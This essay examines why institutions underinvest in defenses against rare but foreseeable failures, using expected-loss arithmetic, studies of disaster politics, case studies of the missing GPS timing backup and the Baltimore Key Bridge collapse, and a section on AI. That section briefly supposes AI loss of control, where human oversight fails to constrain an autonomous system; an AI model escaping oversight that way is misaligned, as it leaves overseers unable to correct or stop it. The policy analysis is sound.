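# Why institutions underinvest in defenses against foreseeable but rare AI failures

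## What it means to underinvest in a rare failure

Underinvestment in rare failures, a problem in public policy and the economics of safety, means spending less on defenses against an unlikely disaster than its expected cost would justify. Institutions often do this even after their own engineers or auditors have warned them. Levees, power grids and medical stockpiles are familiar examples. More recently, researchers have asked whether the same thing is happening with artificial intelligence (AI), where some of the failures that worry them have happened only on a small scale or not at all. In each field, the question is why weaknesses that experts have described in writing go unfixed for years.

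An institution that left a rare failure undefended may have been right to do so, because defenses cost money and unlikely disasters usually don't happen. Distinguishing neglect from sensible thrift takes a few definitions and some arithmetic.

A tail risk is a loss that is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens. The name refers to the thin far end of a probability curve. The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Preparedness means the plans, people, equipment and exercises put in place before an emergency so that the response works, though writers on natural disasters often use the word more broadly to include prevention, such as building levees.

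A failure is foreseeable if people who know the system can describe how it would happen and roughly how bad it would be, even if they can't say when. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a neglected problem of this kind a "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* reproduces their definition, under which at least some people know of the problem, it is getting worse, it will probably become a crisis eventually, and the people in charge either don't prioritize it or respond too slowly to prevent severe damage. The definition doesn't need to require that the problem be getting worse, because a disaster with a steady 1% chance each year still has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in fifty years.

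### A worked example

Institutions underinvest in preventing a rare failure when nobody buys a defense that costs less than the expected loss it would remove. A disaster does not by itself show that anyone spent too little.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost society $50 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. A defense that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the expected loss by $250 million a year, leaving society $150 million a year better off in expectation. If nobody buys the defense, society is underinvesting.

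Clear figures on the value of a defense are rare, but those for US disaster spending are fairly clear. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes across 3,141 American counties. They estimated that $1 spent on preparedness (flood protection, firefighter training, planning for earthquakes and hurricanes) saves about $15 in future damage, more than $7 of it within a single election cycle. In the 2000 cycle, the federal government spent $34.50 per person on relief after disasters and $1.59 per person on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra do not claim to know the best split, and they concede that additional preparedness spending would probably save less per dollar, since governments tend to do the most pressing projects first. Still, the savings would have to fall from about $15 to less than $1 before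 an extra dollar of preparedness lost money.

### Why nobody buys the defense

Four mechanisms can each block the purchase in the worked example, even if everyone involved knows the numbers and reasons correctly.

Ownership of a defense is diffuse when many parties depend on it and none is clearly responsible for paying for it. If ten companies share the $50 billion loss equally, each gains $25 million a year from a defense that costs $100 million, so none pays for it alone. If they split the bill, each pays $10 million and comes out $15 million ahead. But each does even better if the other nine pay, because the defense protects everyone who depends on it, including those that don't contribute. Economists call such a defense a public good. Four companies acting together would only break even, so a profitable deal needs at least five, and someone has to organize it.

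Uncertainty about a danger makes it harder to cooperate on preventing it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments with climate games, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When players were unsure where the threshold lay or what crossing it would do, cooperation collapsed, even among those who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each player expected the others to contribute less, and so contributed less too.

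A budget cycle is the yearly or electoral pattern of funding, in which money arrives after a disaster and fades before the next one. For an official who serves four years, the chance of a term with no disaster is 0.99^4, or about 96%, without the defense and about 98% with it. The official would be spending $400 million to raise that chance by two percentage points. With or without the defense, there will most likely be no disaster during the term, and the spending will then probably look wasted. In the rare term when the defense does prevent a disaster, voters can't easily know that one would have happened.

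New Orleans went through the cycle twice. After Hurricane Betsy in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees, with completion due in 1978. Healy and Malhotra report that the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, three years after Hurricane Katrina struck. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as the top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but concern clearly fell.

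Whether voters are to blame for this is disputed. In Healy and Malhotra's data, a county whose relief spending rose from $1 to $10 per person gave the president's party about 0.77 percentage points more of the vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. This counts against the simplest explanation, that officials neglect prevention because a successor will get the credit. It fits better with the arithmetic above, since a finished levee has no visible benefit until a flood comes. Voters rewarded relief only when it reached individuals as direct payments, so part of the explanation may be that people notice a check more than a floodwall.

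Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% would put prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the reverse. Survey answers may not match how people vote, but Gilens and colleagues also checked ballot measures on disaster prevention and found that these pass about as often as other measures. They suspect that voters rarely hear about prevention spending and that officials misjudge what voters want. In a related survey, summarized in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), the political scientists Bechtel and Mannino likewise traced opposition more to a lack of information about the advantages of preparedness than to a lack of experience with disasters.

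Both sets of findings can be right, because a ballot measure presents prevention to voters by name and a line in a federal budget does not. The electoral problem can arise even when voters are fully rational. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but such voters cannot observe them. The voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than they should, yet re-elect them at very high rates.

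Unpriced tail risk is a rare loss whose cost does not appear in the prices, premiums or liabilities of those who could prevent it. Suppose a firm could spend $100 million on a defense that lowers the yearly chance of disaster by half a percentage point. The firm can lose at most $5 billion before it is bankrupt, so the defense reduces its expected loss by only $25 million, and the firm will not buy it.

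Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, sets out the general case. Suppose a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm L. The socially best x minimizes x + p(x)L. But a firm with assets y, smaller than L, can never pay more than y. If it is liable for every accident it causes and considers only expected costs, it will minimize x + p(x)y instead, and choose less care. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, which gives it a strong reason to take that care. Because its losses are capped, the firm in the worked example also gains nothing from a measure that would shrink the disaster from $50 billion to $10 billion.

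The capped firm gains the same $25 million as each of the ten companies, but the remedy is different. The ten companies bear the whole loss between them, so they could in principle solve the problem by contract. With the capped firm, $45 billion of the loss falls on people outside the firm, who may be too numerous or too unaware of the danger to bargain with it.

When a regulator is missing, no body has both the duty and the power to require companies to check and repair a weakness, so the existing bad incentive goes uncorrected. A regulator could bill each of the ten companies $10 million, or order the capped firm to install the defense as a condition of doing business. An agency that can only study the weakness can't require a repair, and one that has the power to act but no duty to do so can delay indefinitely. Even with a regulator, the weakness may go unrepaired, because the regulator's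 budget is set yearly and its director also faces a 96% chance that four years will pass without a failure.

People are also bad at judging rare events. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that societies can learn from experience to manage the ordinary overuse of shared resources, but rare catastrophes give them too little experience to learn from. Bazerman, in Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), says leaders may also ignore warning signs because it is financially or politically convenient. Psychology can also lead to overspending. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the United States may have spent too much on airline security after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because airport checks are highly visible and the danger was fresh in people's minds.

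### When the probability is a guess

The example assumed that everyone knew the chance was 1%. For most tail risks, nobody knows the probability nearly that well, which weakens the argument, though perhaps less than one might think.

If the yearly chance of a disaster is p, the defense saves an average of half of p times $50 billion a year. That equals its $100 million cost when p is 0.4%, or one disaster in 250 years. So a planner only needs to know that the chance is above 0.4%. If it is 1%, the defense would cover its cost by removing a fifth of the risk instead of half.

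Someone who puts the chance at 0.2% a year, or one disaster in 500 years, should decline the defense. Experience will not settle the disagreement soon. The probability of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the true chance is 1% a year, and about 98% if it is 0.2%. Both sides should therefore expect a quiet decade, so it would be almost no evidence about which estimate is right. Even fifty quiet years would favor the lower estimate by only about three to two.

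A planner who finds 1% and 0.2% equally believable should use the average, 0.6%. The defense then saves $150 million a year and is still worth buying. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify spending nothing, because the higher estimates raise the average.

But that reasoning is easy to abuse. Anyone can raise an average by adding a frightening scenario to it, and a government that spent $100 million a year on each of a thousand imaginable disasters would spend $100 billion a year, much of it on dangers that are not real or defenses that do not work. Mengesha recommends Robust Decision Making, in which planners test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures to see where it fails, without first agreeing on a forecast. This helps people who will never agree on a probability find measures they can all accept, but they still need a rough probability to decide how much to spend.

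### The same problem in AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Compute is the chips, servers and data centers that developers use to train and run those models. An AI agent is a model that takes actions on computers by itself over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND, that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life as agents spread through economic and technical systems.

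Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. This definition closely follows the wording in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also from RAND. The idea has moved from research into legislation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a US Senate bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, among the legal texts that address it.

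Several authors think the mechanisms above apply especially strongly to AI. Mengesha points to diffuse ownership. Developers' published safety policies focus on prevention, such as testing a model before release, and contain little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would act together if prevention failed. All of society would benefit from this readiness, but the burden would fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby staff and equipment. Mengesha does not want less prevention, and accepts that it remains the better investment for the very worst risks.

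The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that competition can discourage spending on defenses. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and in the worked example the defense would then cost the company more than $100 million. The report also describes unpriced risk, meaning that companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on third parties, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly describes firms that deploy unverified agents, keep the gains and leave the wider risk to everyone else. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives a longer list of distortions, including the hope of a government bailout and the overconfidence of founders, and finds many of them in the frontier AI industry. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks,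 concludes that a carefully designed insurance mandate would help.

These are mostly arguments from incentives. They give good reasons to expect underinvestment but don't measure it, and measuring it is much harder for AI than for floods. Healy and Malhotra had years of damage records, but no such record exists for a catastrophic loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no consensus even on which capabilities could lead to such a loss or what the best warning signs would be. People disagree about whether its yearly chance is above or below some equivalent of the 0.4% line.

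### What a handful of disasters can prove

Older technologies have a longer record, and five infrastructure cases illustrate the mechanisms: American networks' reliance on GPS satellites for accurate time, the Baltimore bridge that a ship brought down in 2024, the US medical stockpile after the 2009 flu pandemic, the Texas power grid in winter, and the Year 2000 computer problem. In each case, experts had described the danger in writing and a defense was available. Institutions made the repair in time only in the Year 2000 case.

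A set of cases like this is biased because inquiries follow disasters. If the yearly chance in the worked example were 0.1% instead of 1%, the defense would cost $100 million a year and save an average of $25 million, so turning it down would be correct. But a country that faced a thousand separate risks of that kind, and correctly declined to defend against any of them, would still have about one disaster a year. Investigators would find a written warning and an affordable defense that nobody had bought, just as they would if the decision had been a mistake.

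Another difficulty with looking for causes only among bad outcomes is that the same conditions may be just as common among good ones. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows a similar problem in research on economic growth. Scholars had studied a few fast-growing countries, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil, noticed that all of them repressed or co-opted their labor unions, and concluded that this helped them grow. Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1 to 4 and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression appeared to account for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Many slow-growing countries also repressed labor, but these scholars had not studied them. Geddes wrote that studying only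 the successes yields half of the information needed, which is also true of studying only the failures. Even if every neglected bridge and power grid had diffuse ownership, that would be weak evidence that diffuse ownership caused the neglect until someone checked whether well-kept ones had it too.

Disasters can still rule out some explanations, since one clear case of neglect with a single, undisputed owner would prove that diffuse ownership is not necessary for neglect. The records of each case, such as rejected budget requests and rules that stopped short of a requirement, can also show who knew of the weakness, who could have paid and what reasons they gave for not paying. If ownership of the Year 2000 problem was just as diffuse and institutions paid to fix it anyway, then diffuse ownership is not enough to produce neglect. But this is only one case, and an unusual one because everybody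 knew the date of the failure in advance. Comparing it with the other four cases cannot by itself separate the effect of that deadline from the effect of anything else institutions did differently.

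## Satellite timing without a backup: GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of satellites that the US military operates, supplies the time as well as location. Phone companies, power companies and banks use it to synchronize distant clocks, in some cases to within a few millionths of a second. Government engineers warned in 2001 that the signal is easy to disrupt, and since then a president, a federal department and Congress have each committed the country to a backup. In December 2026 the United States still had no national ground-based backup.

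GPS has never failed across the whole country, so this case was not chosen in hindsight because of a disaster. That removes one source of bias, but it also makes it harder to say whether doing nothing was a mistake.

### How clocks depend on GPS

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver on the ground uses signals from four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. If its antenna is bolted to a roof, the position is known, and the receiver needs only one satellite to correct its clock.

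Phone networks need precise timing because neighboring cell sites can interfere with each other. In one common design, phones take turns transmitting in short time slots. Sites using this design must agree on the time to within one to five microseconds, according to *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security. Without GPS or another reference, their clocks could drift too far apart after about a day, and calls would start to drop. Another design gives phones separate frequencies for sending and receiving. It needs only a steady frequency, which a typical large site could hold for a year without GPS.

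Power companies put instruments along their lines that measure the current and time-stamp each reading, so engineers can compare distant points on the grid and locate faults. The instruments can keep time on their own for several days. Financial firms time-stamp their trades because the order of trades made milliseconds apart determines who owned what.

An organization could buy an atomic clock instead, but GPS is cheaper. According to the Volpe Center's *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), a good GPS timing unit cost less than $10,000, while a good cesium clock cost $40,000 to $60,000. Many phone companies used GPS to correct a less expensive rubidium or quartz clock, which could then keep time without GPS for a week to a month.

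GPS is easy to disrupt because its signal is so weak. The signal reaches the ground with about 10^-16 watts of power, and interference only a few orders of magnitude stronger can make a receiver lose it. A jammer covers the signal with noise, while a spoofer sends a false signal that makes the receiver report the wrong time or place, possibly with no sign of trouble. A severe solar storm could disturb the upper atmosphere for a day or more and make all navigation satellites unusable, including Europe's Galileo system. Jamming is local and fairly common, whereas a storm that severe would affect the whole country, but Mason and colleagues expect one only about once a century.

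### Twenty-five years of warnings

In 1997 a presidential commission on infrastructure objected to a plan to make GPS the country's only radionavigation system by 2010. The White House ordered a study the next year, and the Department of Transportation assigned it to its research arm, the Volpe Center. The department published the study on September 10, 2001. Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001) attributes many months of the delay to security concerns within the government.

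The Volpe Center concluded that GPS needed a backup wherever losing it could endanger lives or do major economic or environmental damage. For timing, it suggested atomic clocks or Loran-C, a network of ground stations that the Coast Guard ran for navigation. Loran-C's signals were far stronger than those of GPS. The center advised the government to keep modernizing Loran-C until it had decided whether to use it as a backup. But the center did not assign probabilities to the threats, and it left the transportation community to decide how much risk was acceptable for each use and who would pay to reduce it.

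A December 2004 directive from President George W. Bush seemed to settle who was responsible for backing up GPS. It required the Secretary of Transportation, in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security, to acquire and operate backups for critical civilian uses. In 2008 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, announced that it would turn Loran-C into eLoran, a more accurate version that would also provide precise time.

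A year later the Obama administration proposed closing Loran-C, which it called obsolete, to save about $190 million over five years. The Coast Guard began switching off the transmitters in February 2010. It pointed out that Loran-C had not been designed as a backup for GPS, but the shutdown also ended the planned upgrade, which was meant to serve as one.

Congress then passed the *National Timing Resilience and Security Act of 2018*, under which the Secretary of Transportation "shall provide for" a land-based alternative timing system. GPS World's *GPS to get terrestrial backup system* reports that the system had to be wireless and hard to disrupt, with a deadline two years from December 2018. But the duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the act appropriated no money. Congress had provided $10 million that year for a technology demonstration, according to *National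 Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018) by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an advocacy group for GPS backups.

The Department of Transportation finished its field demonstration in March 2020, according to Viodi's *Resilient Positioning, Navigation, and Timing* (2021), and reported on products from eleven companies in January 2021, after the deadline for a working system had passed. Several products could supply accurate time, though no single product could replace GPS for every purpose.

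The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, opened an inquiry into alternatives to GPS in March 2025. The inquiry collects comments but doesn't require anyone to build anything. Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT* (2026) reports that a House subcommittee heard five witnesses on the same subject on June 4, 2026 (PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing). The clearest recent purchase is a November contract for positioning and timing from OneWeb's satellites, described in RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). It gives the military a second source of time, but that source is also in space. People were still debating who was responsible for a backup 22 years after the Bush directive gave the job to the Transportation Department. In December, RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) argued that a domestic backup falls within the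 Defense Department's mission.

Britain's effort has also stopped and started. It ran an early eLoran service for ships until the end of 2015, when France and Norway closed transmitters the service depended on. In 2023 the British government announced a single national office for positioning and timing and proposed a new eLoran system under British control, and in 2025 it promised money for one. A British expert quoted in Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026) compares the technology's progress since the wartime original to that from a 1955 television to a modern high-definition set. Britain now has an office and a funding promise, which the American program has lacked, but it is not yet clear whether these will produce a working backup. RNTF's *RFI* (2026) records that in November 2026 the government was still asking suppliers what other systems could provide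 time and position when satellites fail.

### An owner without a budget

GPS timing is an example of diffuse ownership. The Defense Department runs the satellites but is mainly concerned with military users, whose equipment it has been hardening. The Department of Transportation represents civilian users, including those outside transportation, such as phone companies, utilities and banks. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect all of those industries but owns little of their equipment. The FCC can fine people who jam GPS, but state and local police could not when Mason and colleagues wrote. Thousands of private companies could also each buy their own clock.

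Each party can find a reason why someone else should pay for a backup. *National Resilient Timing Architecture* (2022), a slide deck calling for one, lists some objections that supporters of a backup had met: GPS is a Defense Department matter, delivering more time is not the government's responsibility, and the market will provide enough alternatives.

The market has provided some backups. An atomic clock in a bank's basement protects only that bank, so the bank has good reason to buy one, and Mason and colleagues found that large financial firms do. The market is less likely to supply a national time signal, which is a public good like the shared defense in the ten-company example. The market also works less well when the harm falls on others. If a utility saves money by leaving out a backup and the power fails, its customers bear much of the harm. Mason and colleagues, who are generally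 skeptical of government spending here, accept that regulation is appropriate in such cases.

The 2018 act made one cabinet secretary responsible for the backup, which on paper solved the problem of diffuse ownership. But the duty was conditional on money that Congress didn't provide, so the secretary could miss the deadline without clearly breaking the law. A timing backup for phone companies and banks also had to compete with roads and airports for money in a transportation budget. GPS never had a crisis that brought in emergency funds, not even short-lived ones like the medical stockpile's, which faded after the 2009 flu pandemic.

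Naming an owner was not enough to get the backup built. This is some evidence that diffuse ownership alone doesn't explain the neglect, though perhaps not much, because the named owner could not fund the backup. Congress kept control of the spending, and no member of Congress was responsible for the missing system.

### The case for leaving GPS without a backup

It's also possible that Congress was right not to pay. In a 2019 study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the research institute RTI International estimated that a 30-day GPS outage could cost the US economy about $1 billion a day. Trajectory Magazine's *A Vulnerable GPS* gives the total as roughly $35 billion. RTI International concedes in *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy* that such a long outage may be unlikely, but says that the daily loss far outweighs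 the cost of building backups.

That comparison leaves out the probability of an outage. If a $35 billion outage happened once in a thousand years, the expected loss would be $35 million a year, and a backup that prevented only part of that loss would be worth less than $35 million a year.

Mason and colleagues asked how much a backup would save and how often. They did not dispute most of RTI's figures, and their own total for a nationwide outage, $785 million to $1.3 billion a day, is very close to RTI's. The table compares the two sets of estimates, in millions of dollars a day, for the larger sectors and the sectors that depend on timing.

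| Sector | RTI (2017 dollars) | Mason and colleagues (2018 dollars) | Would a timing-only backup help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wireless phone networks | 40 on the first day, 456 by day 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Power grid | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Finance | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Container ports | 224 | 229 | No |
| Ships and boats | 123 | 126 | No |
| Road freight | 138 | 141 | No |
| Consumer maps and location services | 95 | 97 | No |
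| Farming | 41 on average, 503 in planting season | 42 to 514 | No |

Most of the loss from a GPS outage comes from losing location data, which a timing-only backup can't replace. By Mason and colleagues' figures, such a backup would save $18 million a day, about 2% of the lower total. That is $54 million over a three-day solar storm, or an expected saving of about $5 million a decade if one such storm comes each century. They estimate that backup systems would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars over a decade, with timing-only systems near the bottom of that range.

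An eLoran system that also gave positions would save more, $432 million per storm. But $378 million of this is the entire loss to ships and boats, most of which is RTI's estimate of the enjoyment amateur boaters would lose. The boaters would have to buy new receivers to avoid that loss. Losses at container ports are larger, but four ports account for 81% of them, so protecting those ports would be much cheaper than covering the country.

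Among the losses that matter for a timing backup, the two estimates differ most on phone networks. RTI's middle estimate is $10.4 billion over 30 days, while Mason and colleagues put the loss at zero. They think most of the network would be barely affected, because users could redial a dropped call or switch to Wi-Fi, and carriers could send time over fiber-optic cables or even drive atomic clocks to their sites. Mason and colleagues make similar arguments about other sectors, noting that crane operators can work by hand and for longer hours, and that most drivers already know the way to work.

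Some evidence supports this optimism. In January 2007 the US Navy accidentally jammed GPS in downtown San Diego for two hours. About 150 cell towers lost the signal, but the phone companies switched to other ways of keeping time and reported no loss of service to customers. North Korea has jammed GPS in South Korea for days at a time. During a six-day campaign in 2016, jamming was reported at 1,786 South Korean cell sites. Mason and colleagues calculate, by analogy with RTI's model, that the wireless network in the port city of Incheon should have lost 40% of its function by the sixth day, and that the port should have largely shut down for the first five days of April. Phone service was not seriously disrupted, and the port handled more containers in April than in any previous month.

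### How strong is that case?

The Korean evidence is weaker than it looks because the jamming was regional, a limit Mason and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers in Incheon could get help and accurate time from places where GPS still worked. In a national outage, every carrier would be looking for another source of time simultaneously. RTI warned that its estimates were very uncertain because such an outage has never happened.

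Phone networks have also changed since the estimate of zero, which assumed that most American sites used the design that needs only a steady frequency. Carriers have since built 5G networks that rely heavily on time slots and therefore on accurate time. Mason and colleagues foresaw that small 5G sites might stop working without GPS, but they thought carriers could design around the problem. Their conclusion depends on industries keeping their existing backups, which is uncertain because backups cost money while GPS is free.

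As a rough calculation, suppose a timing-only backup costs $30 million a year and every carrier connects to it. Counting RTI's phone losses would add at least $120 million to the savings in a three-day solar storm, but the total expected savings would still be only about $17 million a decade, against a cost of $300 million. The backup is therefore not worth buying for solar storms alone, whichever study is right. For a 30-day outage, the choice of study matters much more. If RTI is right about the phones, the backup is worth its cost when the chance of such an outage is above about 0.3% a year, or once in 350 years. If Mason and colleagues are right, the chance would have to be above 5% a year, or about once in 18 years.

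So the decision depends mostly on how likely a very long outage is, and nobody knows. Mason and colleagues say there is too little data to estimate defensible probabilities. They consider an attack on the satellites implausible, since an enemy would have to destroy dozens of them in high orbits and also disable Galileo. An enemy capable of that could also attack a few radio towers on the ground. Brian Weeden, a space security expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *USG Should Beware Exaggerated GPS Threats* (2021), agrees that the risks are real but some people have overstated them.

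*PNT Resilience for an Era of Great Power Competition*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats the threat as more serious. It cites Russia's pursuit of a possible nuclear weapon in orbit that could destroy satellites, and argues that a ground-based system would make an attack on GPS less worthwhile. If so, a backup would reduce the chance of an outage as well as the damage, and the calculations above leave out the reduced chance. Mason and colleagues also left out military uses, because their assignment covered only civilian ones.

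Their study is more favorable to a timing backup than its summary suggests. In the final chapter, they list a backup among four federal measures that are cost-effective or close to it. The others are sharing information about GPS threats and setting standards, letting local police fine people who use jammers, and extending commercial positioning systems to neglected areas. In RNTF's *RAND*, Pat Diamond, a member of the government's GPS advisory board who runs a network company, complains that the study's case against duplicating GPS obscures this finding. The Department of Transportation also distanced itself from the study, according to Inside GNSS's *PNT*.

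The US government was therefore probably right not to spend billions on a second GPS. Its failure to buy a cheap timing system is harder to defend, but not clearly wrong. If the chance of a month-long outage is one in a thousand each year, even the losses RTI estimated for phone service wouldn't justify spending $30 million a year.

None of this shows that officials left GPS without a backup because they had weighed the costs. Apart from the 2010 decision that Loran-C was unnecessary, the main decisions on record before 2021 were commitments to build a backup. RAND published its argument against one more than 16 years after the Bush directive and more than two years after Congress required one. If officials had judged the backup a poor investment, they could have canceled those commitments, and companies would not have kept waiting for a public signal that might never come. Instead, officials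 left the commitments in place without the money to carry them out.

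## The Baltimore bridge that no rule required anyone to check

Ships have knocked down several American bridges. On May 9, 1980, a 609-foot cargo ship, the Summit Venture, ran into a violent storm in Tampa Bay, Florida, and hit a pier of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge. About 1,300 feet of roadway fell into the bay, along with a bus, a pickup truck and six cars, and 35 people died.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, then asked the Federal Highway Administration to develop standards for protecting bridge piers from ships. According to NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), the highway administration and eleven states paid for research, and in 1991 the state highway officials' association, AASHTO, published a guide to calculating the chance that a ship will bring down a bridge. New bridges on the National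 Highway System must now pass a version of that calculation, but AASHTO only recommended it for existing bridges.

The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore opened in 1977. Its owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had not done the calculation before March 26, 2024, when the container ship Dali lost power, hit one of the piers and brought the bridge down.

### How to calculate the chance of a collapse

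The guide's main method multiplies five numbers for each pier and each class of ship:

AF = N × PA × PG × PC × PF

- AF is the annual frequency of collapse, which for rare events is almost the same as the chance of a collapse in one year.
- N is the number of ships of that type, size and load that pass each year.
- PA is the chance that a ship goes off course, for whatever reason.
- PG is the chance that an off-course ship hits the pier, which depends mostly on the width of the channel and how close to it the pier stands.
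- PC is the chance that the hit causes a collapse, which depends on the ship's weight and speed and on how much sideways force the pier can withstand.
- PF is a correction for anything that would stop the ship first, such as an island. It is 1 for an unprotected pier and smaller for a protected one.

Suppose 4,000 ships a year pass an unprotected pier, one in 10,000 goes off course, 5% of those hit the pier, and 10% of the hits cause a collapse. The annual frequency of collapse is 4,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one collapse in 500 years. An engineer adds up the results for all the piers and ship classes and compares the total with AASHTO's limit, which is 0.001 for a typical bridge and 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years, for a critical one. The Key Bridge was critical because it was part of a road network the military would need in an emergency.

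After the collapse, the NTSB did the calculation for the Key Bridge using recent ship traffic and got 0.002921, almost 30 times the limit. The two piers on either side of the shipping channel accounted for 98% of the total. The table shows what these yearly figures mean over longer periods, including the 47 years the bridge stood.

| | Yearly chance | One collapse in | Chance over 47 years | Chance over 100 years |
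| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key Bridge | 0.29% | 342 years | 13% | 25% |
| Limit for a typical bridge | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 5% | 10% |
| Limit for a critical bridge | 0.01% | 10,000 years | 0.5% | 1% |

The 13% is too high for the bridge's history because ships were much smaller in the 1970s and 1980s. Over the eight years after the Panama Canal's 2016 expansion, which let larger ships reach the East Coast, the chance of collapse was about 2%. So the collapse was unlikely, and decades of safe operation gave Maryland little evidence about the risk. Ocean-going ships passed under the bridge 3,775 times in 2023. At that level of traffic, the annual risk equals roughly one expected collapse per 1.3 million passages.

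The NTSB did this calculation knowing that the bridge had fallen, which is a reason for some suspicion. But the accident isn't one of the inputs, and Maryland could have gathered the same data on traffic, the channel and the piers in 2023.

### The night of the collapse

The Dali was 984 feet long and about 3,200 feet from the bridge when it first lost power. NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the blackout to a single loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from going fully into its socket. The ship lost its engine and steering and drifted toward Pier 17, which stood 200 feet outside the channel. A pilot on board asked a dispatcher to have the bridge closed, and police cleared it of traffic about 48 seconds before the impact. Nobody warned the road crew working on the bridge, and six of them died.

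The impact was more than four times what the pier could withstand. The bridge had some protection, including four dolphins, round concrete-and-steel structures in the water meant to stop or deflect ships. The Dali passed the dolphins without touching any.

After the NTSB's final report, the Maryland Transportation Authority still called the collapse the "sole fault" of the Dali, according to CBS News. The NTSB named the ship's loss of power as the probable cause, but it listed the bridge's lack of protection as a contributing cause. The lack of protection matters more for prevention. Large ocean-going ships hit American bridges 328 times between 2002 and 2023, mostly without serious harm, and investigators cited a loss of power, propulsion or steering in only 18 cases. Others involved wind, currents, or pilots misjudging a turn or the height of the bridge. Better wiring would have prevented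 few of these strikes, but a well-protected pier can survive a hit from a ship that went off course for any reason.

### Why nobody had done the calculation

No federal body had the power to order an assessment of the Baltimore bridge's ship collision risk. The NTSB explains that the highway administration can require owners to assess an existing bridge only for the weight of traffic it can carry. AASHTO can't require anything of an owner. This is a narrow case of a missing regulator, since federal rules covered ship collisions for new bridges and wear and damage for old ones, but nobody was responsible for assessing the risk of ship collisions with old bridges.

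The regular inspections checked the condition of the Key Bridge, but not whether its pier protection could withstand a modern ship. Fenders from 1977 can be in perfect condition and still be far too weak. Inspectors rated the bridge satisfactory in 2021 and 2023 and found its pier protection in place and working. FreightWaves' *NTSB faults Maryland in Key Bridge collapse* reports that Governor Wes Moore defended the state by saying that the bridge had passed every federal safety assessment for 30 years.

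In 1980, the year of the Skyway disaster, a container ship called the Blue Nagoya lost its steering and hit the Baltimore bridge's Pier 17, the same pier that the Dali later destroyed. The fender stopped the ship, which weighed about a tenth as much as the Dali, but the collision wrecked the fender. Maryland rebuilt it to the original design.

New safety rules often exempt existing structures, for good reason. Moving or strengthening the piers of a finished bridge can cost far more than designing them properly in the first place, so a rule that makes sense for new bridges may be wasteful for old ones. But the expense of rebuilding is no reason to skip calculating the risk, which takes an engineer and some traffic data. Without that calculation, nobody can tell which old bridges are worth protecting.

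The exemption was also based on the year a bridge was built, even though the danger depended on the ships passing under it. When the Key Bridge opened in 1977, the largest container ships were about 700 feet long, and some are now over 1,300 feet. The weight of cargo moving through Baltimore rose by 72% between 2013 and 2023. A bridge that was acceptably safe when it opened could therefore become dangerous without any change to its structure, and no rule required anyone to reassess it.

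### What Maryland knew

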